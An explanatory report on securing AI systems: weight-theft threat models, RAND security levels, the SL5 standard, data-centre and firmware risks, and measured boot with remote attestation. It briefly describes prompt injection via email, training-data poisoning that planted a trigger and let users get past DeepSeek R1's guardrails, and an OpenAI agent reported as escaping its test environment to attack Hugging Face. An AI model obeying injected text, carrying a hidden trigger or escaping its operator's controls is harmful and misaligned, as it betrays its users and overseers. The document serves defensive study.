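# Securing AI Systems: Combining Cybersecurity, Trusted Hardware and AI Research

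## What AI security protects, and against whom

AI security means protecting AI systems against people or programs that try to steal, tamper with, disable or manipulate them. An AI system here includes the model, its training data, the machines that run it, the private information users give it and its behaviour when running. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, which has been used for decades to guard files, networks and machines. The rest is newer, and it exists because modern models learn their behaviour from data instead of having it written line by line by programmers.

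### The parts of an AI system

A large language model is a program with many adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. During training, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, and at each step the program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the right token slightly more likely next time. After enough of these adjustments, the numbers encode grammar, facts and considerable skill at tasks such as programming. Further training on chosen examples and graded answers turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

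Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in files that a computer can copy like any others, though the files are large. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, put the leading models of the time in the terabytes. To use the model, a company loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic. Software around the model can also connect it to tools such as a file store or a mail account. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, that software carries out the request and gives the result to the model as text. An agent is a model that works towards a goal through many such steps.

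Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant that reads their email. An AI developer trained the model and runs it in a data centre, and the company pays for access. The assistant summarises incoming mail, searches the company's files, and drafts and sends replies. Each time, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the emails into one text, which the model reads as a single stream of tokens.

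A model's weights are the obvious target for theft. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the work of data collection and research. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers, from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the copy without monitoring or restrictions.

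### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort harms by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Applied to the email assistant and the model behind it, they give a grid of things that can go wrong:

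| | Confidentiality fails | Integrity fails | Availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief copies the files and runs the model unsupervised | Someone changes the numbers, and the developer serves a model it never tested | Someone wipes the files or the servers that hold them |
| Training data | Private or proprietary documents leak | An attacker plants examples that teach the model something harmful | The developer loses the data and cannot retrain |
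| User data | Staff email reaches an outsider | Someone changes a stored file that the assistant relies on | The assistant cannot open the mailbox |
| Model behaviour | An outsider reconstructs the model's abilities from its answers | The assistant obeys an attacker | Hostile text makes the assistant refuse or stall |

The first three rows would be familiar to anyone who has protected a database, but the bottom row would not. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) attribute the difference to how AI models acquire their behaviour. To change how conventional software behaves, an attacker has to change the code, and security tools can flag a changed line. An attacker who slips examples into training data changes what the model learns, and the finished weights show no obvious sign of it. Banerjee and Aarne also argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three properties, since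 outages cost companies money directly and RAND's study has at least laid out the problem of theft. They are arguing for the importance of their own subject, but they can point to an incident. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

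The three properties divide harms more neatly than they divide attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the property that the attacker violates. It lists prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's, under availability, integrity and privacy. It also lists prompt injection under a fourth category, misuse, which covers attackers who get a model to do what its operator forbids. A draft successor that NIST (2026) released in November has a separate index for attacks on agents.

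Agents raise another problem for this scheme. Suppose the email assistant forwards an invoice. Sending it to the company's accountant is fine, but sending it to a stranger because of instructions in an email is a serious failure. Both actions use the same permission, so a list of permissions cannot settle whether the assistant did the right thing. For this reason, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds "contextual security" to the list of goals: an agent's actions should stay in line with what its user intended and free of an adversary's influence. One could instead call this integrity of behaviour and keep to three properties.

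### Who the attackers are

No system is secure against everybody, so security work starts from a threat model: a statement of what is under protection, from which attacker, with what access and resources. For the attacker's side, the usual vocabulary in AI security comes from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts hostile operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, each of which gives a rough ceiling:

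| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with little money and a lot of access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
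| OC4 | 100 people of varied professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

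OC4 and OC5 operations differ partly in frequency. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND pairs each class with a security level of the same number, a set of defences that should stop operations in that class.

The classes matter because the same attack can be likely to succeed for one attacker and unlikely for another. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that trains and runs a model, while a top state would have more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 people, most of whom commented on only a minority of the study's 38 attack methods, and they agreed much more about the three weaker classes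 than about the two strongest. RAND also thinks its estimates may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

Weak attackers can still do harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same classes to a different asset, the research know-how behind a model, and their experts judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems or deceive employees. The scale may also be out of date. It classifies attackers by their staff and budget, but AI now does some of the staff's work, so a $10,000 operation can probably achieve more than it could when RAND drew up the classes. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords.

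A larger limit is that RAND built the scale for the theft of weights. It left out training-data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are less likely to form part of a theft. The scale therefore ranks attackers by their ability to steal weights, although some attacks require no break-in. Pliny the Liberator did not have to break into DeepSeek, and anyone with an email account can send the assistant a message.

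### Where AI security stops

AI security is closely related to AI safety, and people often confuse the two terms. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as dealing with unintended harm and security as dealing with deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with an example from communications engineering. To detect errors caused by random noise on a line, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again to see whether the two match. An attacker can get past this check by altering the message and computing a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a message authentication code, which takes a secret key to produce.

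Separating safety from security by intent works well for most cases. A medical system can keep its records secure and still give biased advice, which is a safety failure, and a self-driving car that behaves well in normal traffic may be open to remote hacking. The distinction is harder to draw when the AI system itself is the attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls this a "control incident". It defines the term as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor any adversary told it to take. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out, an agent that acts on a prompt injection or a planted backdoor therefore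 counts as instructed. Such an agent is the target of an attack, whereas in a control incident the agent is the source of the problem.

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The event was both a failure by OpenAI to control its own system and an intrusion at Hugging Face. It made little difference to Hugging Face's defenders that the intruder was a program, so a definition of AI security needs to include programs as well as people among the attackers.

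The use of AI in cybersecurity is also a separate subject. Most of what GAO covers falls under it, such as criminals using AI to write better phishing emails and defenders using it to scan code and network traffic. In these cases AI is the tool, and the target may be something other than an AI system, such as a router. NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile* of December 2025 separates "Secure" (protecting AI systems), "Defend" (using AI for defence) and "Thwart" (resisting attacks that use AI), but notes that they overlap.

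Definitions of AI security differ on whether it includes using AI for cybersecurity. The narrow definition appears in the statement of task for the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a forthcoming paper from the US scientific academies, which emphasizes securing AI systems "rather than the use of AI for offensive or defensive cybersecurity". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define the term much more broadly in *AI Security Priorities*, a joint agenda from RAND and the AI security company Irregular. They say it once meant mainly research on fooling image classifiers and poisoning their data, but now covers everything at the intersection of cybersecurity and AI. Their definition includes protecting model weights, using AI tools for cyber defence, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and containing AI agents that may be malicious.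 Some people also use the term for AI's whole role in national security strategy, which the agenda mostly leaves aside.

The wide definition is practical because the same engineers often do all of these jobs. It also suits three of the agenda's twelve authors, who work for Irregular. The disclosure statement says that several recommendations could expand the market for the company's services, so RAND asked independent reviewers to look for that bias. More seriously, if AI security is defined as whatever lies where cybersecurity and AI meet, the claim that it needs both kinds of expertise is true by definition and can't be meaningfully tested. Under the narrow definition the claim could be false, so this report uses "AI security" in the narrow sense from here on.

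### Five attacks on the email assistant

The assistant illustrates the claim. The five attacks below target the assistant or its underlying model, and each is listed with the person most likely to notice it.

1. A thief gets into the developer's network and copies the weights. The model goes on answering exactly as before, so an AI researcher who studied its behaviour would see nothing. A network security engineer might see strange logins, or terabytes leaving the building.

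2. Someone alters the firmware, the low-level software that starts a server's components before the operating system loads. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists this beside weight theft and poisoning among the threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware can hide from monitoring software that runs on top of it. Catching it is a job for a hardware security specialist, who compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, taken before it runs, with the value it ought to have.

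3. An attacker seeds public web pages with text that ends up in the training data, and the model learns to treat any email with a certain odd phrase as coming from the boss. The access logs are clean, and the weights are exactly the ones that training produced, so a fingerprint check passes too. This one falls to machine-learning staff who audit the data or test the model, and they may still miss it if no test contains the phrase.

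4. A paying customer of the developer sends hundreds of thousands of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Every request carries a valid key. The security team sees a busy customer, or several customers who share a payment card, and it takes someone who knows how models learn to recognise the questions as a training set.

5. An outsider emails an employee, and a line in the message tells the assistant to find password-reset emails and forward them. The assistant sends the mail from its own account, which it has permission to do. A NIST workshop with more than 400 participants took up this kind of blind spot in May 2026: according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection at all. An AI specialist would know the trick on sight, if anyone thought to show them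 the email. A security engineer who had never heard of it could still have asked, before any of this happened, why the assistant was able to send mail to strangers.

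## Protecting model weights with conventional security

Of the five attacks on the email assistant, theft of the weights is the one that ordinary security staff know best how to fight. The weights are very large files that belong in a few known places, and security staff have long experience guarding such files. RAND (2024) chose to study weights partly because an AI company's other secrets are much harder to protect. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the developer never had sole control of it. By contrast, hardly anyone needs to read the weights in full, even though the company uses them all day.

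Protecting weights matters only for developers that keep them private, because a company gains nothing by guarding its own copies of a model that anyone can download.

### Fewer copies, fewer people

An AI company that takes no precautions can easily lose track of its weights. Training saves a version at intervals, researchers take copies for experiments, and engineers put more copies on the servers that answer customers. Each copy gives attackers another target, so RAND advises companies to keep all copies on a limited number of systems, control who can access those systems, monitor what they do there, and reduce the number of people who have permission.

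The people who remain on the access list can usually do their work without holding the weights. Most need to send the model inputs and read its outputs, or to run a fixed procedure on it, and a company can let them do this through an interface that can't return the weights. A hacker who takes over a researcher's account can then misuse the model but can't copy it.

Insiders are harder to stop because they have legitimate access. Companies usually respond with an insider-threat programme, which brings together security, personnel and legal staff. Personnel staff take part because disputes with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede insider crimes, and lawyers take part because monitoring employees can easily violate their privacy. Companies can also require two people to approve any sensitive action, such as moving the weights. An attacker then has to bribe or deceive both,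 and rotating the pairs makes it harder for two colleagues to conspire.

RAND's list also includes using several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights, and hiring a third party to try to break in. Some companies have gone further. In October 2024 Anthropic said it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

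Few of these measures are unusual, but RAND found in May 2024 that none of those on its list was in wide use at the leading AI companies. It thought the companies could adopt all of them within a year.

### From 38 attacks to five levels

To work out how much protection is enough, RAND first compiled a list of 38 attack vectors for stealing weights, in nine categories, from simple tricks played on employees to a military takeover of the site. RAND normally listed an attack only if it could find a real case of someone using it successfully against a digital system. It made exceptions when several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or when most of those who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely to work soon. Several of the AI-specific attacks were included under the second exception.

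RAND then estimated how likely each of its five classes of attacker was to succeed with each attack, and proposed defences for the matching security levels. The defences range from basic, off-the-shelf measures at SL1 to advanced network isolation at SL5. Some of the measures RAND recommended for SL5 were not yet feasible in 2024.

The levels mark points on a continuum, and RAND offered them as guidelines, not as a scheme for certifying companies. Two assessors could therefore reasonably disagree about a company's level.

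A benchmark of this kind still leaves a company's engineers with many details to work out. For the middle level, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) supplies much of that detail. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, designed so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. The controls come from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security requirements that many American organisations already follow. Many entries in the catalogue are templates with blanks. For example, one requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which actions, so a version for AI can name operations on model weights. Security staff and auditors who already know the catalogue need to learn only how the AI version differs.

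### How long a theft takes

A thief who gets past every other defense still has to transfer the files out. The time this takes is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, is 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. The transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

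| Outbound speed available to the thief | 8 bits per weight (1 terabyte) | 4 bits per weight (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 13 years |

The last column accounts for a thief compressing the weights before transferring them. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 halves the transfer time but loses some quality. To set a sensible limit, a network engineer therefore has to ask an AI expert how small a model can get before it is no longer worth stealing.

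If copying the weights out takes three months, the company's monitoring staff have three months to notice, and the model may be out of date by the end. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes slowing the transfer the last line of defence for weights. It calls for hardware on the outbound connection that physically caps how much data can leave. A hacker who controlled every computer inside could not raise the cap by changing software, and the cap would keep working even if nobody detected the theft.

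The cap works only if the weights are far larger than the data that legitimately leaves. This is easily true for a research group. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for some 600 people each reading answers at 50 tokens per second. It stops being true for a popular product, because a million people reading at that speed need 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would have the full terabyte in six days.

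A bandwidth cap does not protect smaller secrets. A one-page description of a new training method might be 3,000 characters long, which would take about a fortieth of a second to send over the same 1-megabit connection. The cap also does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

The cap makes researchers' work less convenient. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within it, such as doing more of the analysis next to the weights and sending out only the results, or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, though researchers often want that reasoning. The cap hinders training across several sites the most. In ordinary training, machines repeatedly exchange adjustments for all the weights. At 8 bits per adjustment, a single uncompressed exchange for the trillion-weight model would take 93 days at 1 megabit per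 second. Sites could instead exchange adjustments by delivering encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one delivery a day could be enough for some kinds of training, but they admit that their rules may make training across distant sites infeasible.

### What SL5 would look like

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote the standard with help from security staff at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head. The first version came out in March 2026. The online edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls. That is far fewer than RAND's set for SL3, because the first version covers only what companies need to arrange years ahead. A complete version would add most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

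Everything at SL5 sits on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept in a smaller zone within it, where code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs, and where programmers can't experiment interactively. The cap on outbound data applies at the edge of this zone. In the rest of the network, researchers and AI agents can run experimental code more freely, inside confined environments. Encrypted links can extend the network to other buildings. Each link uses two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. The Task Force is not sure that even this would protect long-distance links from a leading state.

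A model on a closed network can't serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit because they are mainly considering a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they expect the company to earn more by using such a model in the laboratory than by selling access to it. RAND, by contrast, assumed in its 2024 study that the common uses of a leading model require it to be online nearly all the time. The model behind the email assistant, which businesses rent over the internet, could not run inside this network. A company that wanted both the protection of a closed network and paying customers would have to keep its best model on that network and sell access to a different one, or accept weaker protection for whatever it sells.

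### Why the work has to start years ahead

For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues start from the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a listener outside might use to reconstruct what the computers are doing. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors, and no wireless devices are allowed inside. Builders need to include the shielding in the original design as far as possible, and a company that has already filled a hall with running machines can't add all these protections on short notice.

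Chips take even longer to change. The standard calls for accelerators that keep the weights secret even from their host computers, and no product on the market fully meets that requirement. Manufacturers take years to develop new security features, and a customer can influence a chip only before its design is final.

Staffing is the least certain part of the plan. The Task Force sorts jobs into five tiers of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each step. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Building up enough vetted staff takes time. The Task Force also lists as an open question whether a private company can vet people well enough to find an agent of a foreign intelligence service, since it lacks a government's powers and files. The Task Force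 thinks government help may be necessary.

It does not expect companies to work under these conditions today, but aims to have everything ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about how valuable or dangerous future models will be, but the schedule is tight. OpenAI has said that it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, which is the situation the standard is meant for. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own description, says that without a change of course SL5 will probably come too late for it.

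### How AI data centres differ from supercomputers

Governments and universities have run supercomputers for decades, and NIST already has security guidance for them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, examines how much of that guidance applies to AI data centers. Both kinds of site have the same four zones, for computing, storage, user access and administration. They differ mostly in who uses them and how large they are.

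An AI data centre puts more strain on its entry zone than a supercomputer does. A supercomputer typically runs scientific simulations, while an AI data centre may take requests from the general public all day, through a gateway that passes them to the model. Its operator has to keep records of the requests and answers, partly to catch customers who use the answers to copy the model. The data centre also pulls in outside data for training, and the model may fetch documents from elsewhere while it answers. For some high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the speed of the gateways in both directions, which is the same idea as the cap in the SL5 standard.

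Several customers may also share the same chips. If the operator doesn't properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one. The parties also have reason to distrust one another. A model's owner wants to hide the weights from the operator, users want to keep their data private, and the operator worries that a customer's code may attack its machines.

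New AI data centres can be far bigger than the largest traditional supercomputers, and at that scale some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour. These frequent failures make it harder for security staff to spot unusual events caused by an intruder. Each server also contains a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and update the server remotely. An attacker who gains control of this computer can use it to tamper with the server's firmware.

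Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. Their draft is meant to prepare for such guidelines, but it covers only the computing environment. NIST has left the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to separate work, including several of the things that take longest to arrange. The SL5 Task Force has borrowed rules for buildings from the intelligence agencies, but says they may need updates and additions for AI data centres.

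### Where the leading companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account appeared in Daily Sabah, could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

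Most of the coverage was about Chinese state hackers, and SL3 was never meant to be enough to stop them. But SL3 is also the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, so a company slightly below it can't be fully confident of stopping those either. RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months, which suggests that the companies could close at least this gap fairly soon.

In the press accounts, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that defending the most powerful models against states was a national security problem that government and industry had to solve together, and that it would take more investment. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report, according to Free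 Press Journal, that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required.

Anthropic has since delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay. The company has also set up highly restricted groups of machines for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry. Fixing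 them helps, but an attacker with similar tools could have found many of them first.

Few cases of stolen or leaked weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. There is no public evidence that a state has stolen weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out that the Financial Times report contained none, and Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, caused the delay. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that had stolen weights would have strong reason to keep quiet.

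### The cost to research

The main objection to these security measures is that they slow down AI research, which depends on people trying things quickly and discussing the results. Rosen, who wants better security, agrees that it has drawbacks, since companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, check suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, add that overly strict rules could keep small companies out of the field and weaken American ones against foreign rivals. If a company with weaker security takes the lead as a result, the most capable model may be poorly protected.

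The strength of this objection depends on the security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assessed the burden of protecting research know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because it exists in conversations, documents and people's memories. They found that even for know-how, SL1 and SL2 add very little to daily work and SL3 is probably achievable within a recognisable corporate structure. Speed is therefore a poor reason for falling short of SL3. The objection is much stronger at SL4 and SL5, which may involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to change how a company operates.

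Companies can reduce the cost by protecting some assets more strictly than others. Weights are easier to isolate than know-how, and a company could reasonably protect its weights at level four and its know-how at level two if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. The two zones in the SL5 standard serve the same purpose, because the strictest rules apply only in the inner zone, where people work directly with the weights. Nobody will know how much research can be done outside the inner zone until a company tries it.

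Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and said American models usually lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. A rival that stole the best model's weights would immediately eliminate that model's lead. A six-week delay seems worthwhile if it prevents such a theft, but nobody can say how much it reduces the risk. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes Amodei as saying that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

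A delay hurts less if competitors have to accept it too, which is an argument for common rules. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", and Amodei himself has called for legislation. Mitch and colleagues compare four arrangements: security standards enforced by the government, conditions for selling to the government, certification run by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. They expect voluntary cooperation to provide the least protection, though it would also be the least burden on companies. Government standards would cover every high-risk developer and offer the best chance of defences that could stop a state, but would place the greatest burden on the industry.

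## Hardware roots of trust and attestation

A company enforces most of its controls on weights with software, and that software depends on other software underneath it. Suppose a security program on the email assistant's server checks that the accelerator's driver (the program that operates the chip) is genuine. It reads the driver file through the operating system, computes a hash (a short value that changes if any part of the file changes), and compares it with a list of approved hashes. An attacker who controls the operating system can give the security program the genuine file and run a different one.

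Adding another program to check the operating system only moves the problem down a level, because the attacker may have compromised the firmware. An altered copy of a program can print any message about its own integrity that the original can.

### Attacks below the operating system

Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware remains after an administrator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks. Graphics chips, network cards and storage controllers also have their own firmware. An attacker can, for example, rent a whole physical server, plant code in the motherboard memory chip that holds the start-up firmware, and leave it there for the next customer.

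Attackers can also get in through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small remote-management computer, because it works independently of the operating system. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that let an attacker skip the login remotely. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates its severity 10.0, the top of the usual scale. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack, but it was CISA that decided to list the flaw.

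A hardware root of trust is a component that holds secret keys and begins the checks on everything that runs later. Nothing checks the root itself, so its designers try to keep it small and hard to change.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot blocks code that lacks a valid signature. The maker signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the maker has fixed in the hardware. The firmware then checks the next program in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

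Secure boot stops an attacker from running new firmware they can't sign, but not from installing an old version with a known flaw, because the maker's signature on that version is still valid. The chip needs a separate record of which versions are too old. Secure boot also doesn't let a remote customer verify that the checks ran, since a machine with them switched off can still report that they are on.

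Measured boot records what runs but doesn't block anything. Before each program starts, the previous one hashes the new program's code or settings and stores the hash, called a measurement, in a protected register. An outdated driver and a current one produce different measurements even if both have valid signatures, so another party can later decide which to accept.

People often confuse secure boot with measured boot. Rajwade (2026), in *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, writes that a Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip, detects altered code and "refuses to validate the boot". On its own, the module only stores a record of the code that ran, and something else has to read that record and act on it. Most servers use both secure boot, which blocks unsigned code, and measured boot, which shows which signed code ran.

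### The hash chain

The register can't simply hold the latest measurement, because a malicious program could overwrite it with a harmless-looking one. Software can only extend the register, using this rule:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at a fixed value when the machine resets. Each new value depends on every measurement so far and on their order.

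In this toy version, the register starts at 0, and H multiplies the old register by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. Below, five programs load normally and then load again after somebody has changed the accelerator driver.

| Program | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with changed driver | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 288 | 172 | 288 | 172 |
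| Operating system | 905 | 109 | 905 | 109 |
| Accelerator driver | 137 | 900 | 521 | 284 |
| Model-serving program | 660 | 960 | 660 | 648 |

The final program is identical in both runs, but the register ends at 648 instead of 960. The changed driver can add more measurements but can't erase its own, because the operating system recorded it before the driver ran.

An attacker can cheat the toy rule just by loading one more program whose measurement is 424. The register becomes 7 × 648 + 424 = 4,960, and the last three digits are 960 again. A real hash function prevents this because it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output. SHA-384, a common choice, has 2^384 possible outputs, and nobody knows a method for producing a particular one that is much better than guessing.

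No earlier program can measure the first program in the chain, so makers put it in read-only memory inside the chip, where neither an attacker nor the maker can rewrite it. This also makes its bugs permanent. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of several older iPhones, and Apple can't repair it.

### How a key server decides

A record inside a machine is useful only if someone elsewhere can trust it and act on it. Remote attestation provides that trust by having the machine send a signed report of its hardware and software. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) adds that the recipient must use the report to decide whether to grant some privilege, because a log offers no protection if nobody reads it. For model weights, the obvious privilege is access to the decryption key.

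Suppose the developer behind the email assistant rents servers in another company's data centre. It stores the weights there in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a key server in its own building. A rented machine gets the key as follows:

1. The machine starts from its read-only code. Each program measures the next, extends the register and adds a line to a log of what it loaded.
2. The machine requests the key, and the key server sends back a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Without one, an attacker could save an honest report from yesterday and send it again after changing the software.
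3. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. Its root of trust signs a report containing the register, the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The key server checks the signature, using a certificate in which the chip's maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The key server recomputes the chain from the log. If the result matches the signed register, the log is accurate, and the key server can compare each line with its list of approved software.
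6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key from the report. Only the machine that holds the temporary private key can open it.

The temporary key pair stops an attack in which a compromised machine forwards the nonce to a clean one and passes off the clean machine's report as its own. The report would contain the clean machine's public key, so the compromised machine couldn't decrypt the reply.

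Suppose a data centre employee installs a driver that copies the weights to a file as they load. The driver passes secure boot because the employee signed it with a stolen key. In the toy numbers, the register ends at 648. An accurate log contains the measurement 521, which isn't on the approved list. A log forged to show 137 instead gives 960, which doesn't match the signed 648. In both cases the key server refuses to release the key, and the weights file on disk stays unreadable.

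An ordinary driver update would have the same effect if nobody had added it to the list first. False alarms are expensive in AI data centres, and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this technology, worries that one wrong signal could lead operators to condemn hardware worth millions. A large AI supercomputer also needs nearly all of its parts to work at once. If a job needs 1,000 servers and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing the check by mistake, the chance that all of them pass is only about 37 percent. An operator in that position will be tempted to use machines that failed the check.

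So far the chain covers only programs. To include the weights, the model-serving program can hash them and extend the register with the result. Hashing a terabyte at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes, or less if the work is split across processors. The developer can also encrypt the weights in a way that attaches a check value, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. Rajwade lists a hash of the weights among the contents of an attestation report, but the report will include that hash only if a program in the chain has recorded it.

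### TPM, DICE and the open designs

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the oldest widely used design. It is either a small chip on the motherboard or a protected function inside the main processor. It holds keys for signing reports and registers that software can extend. It can also lock a secret and release it only when the registers hold chosen values, which lets a machine protect its disk without a key server. TPM 2.0, the current version, is an international standard.

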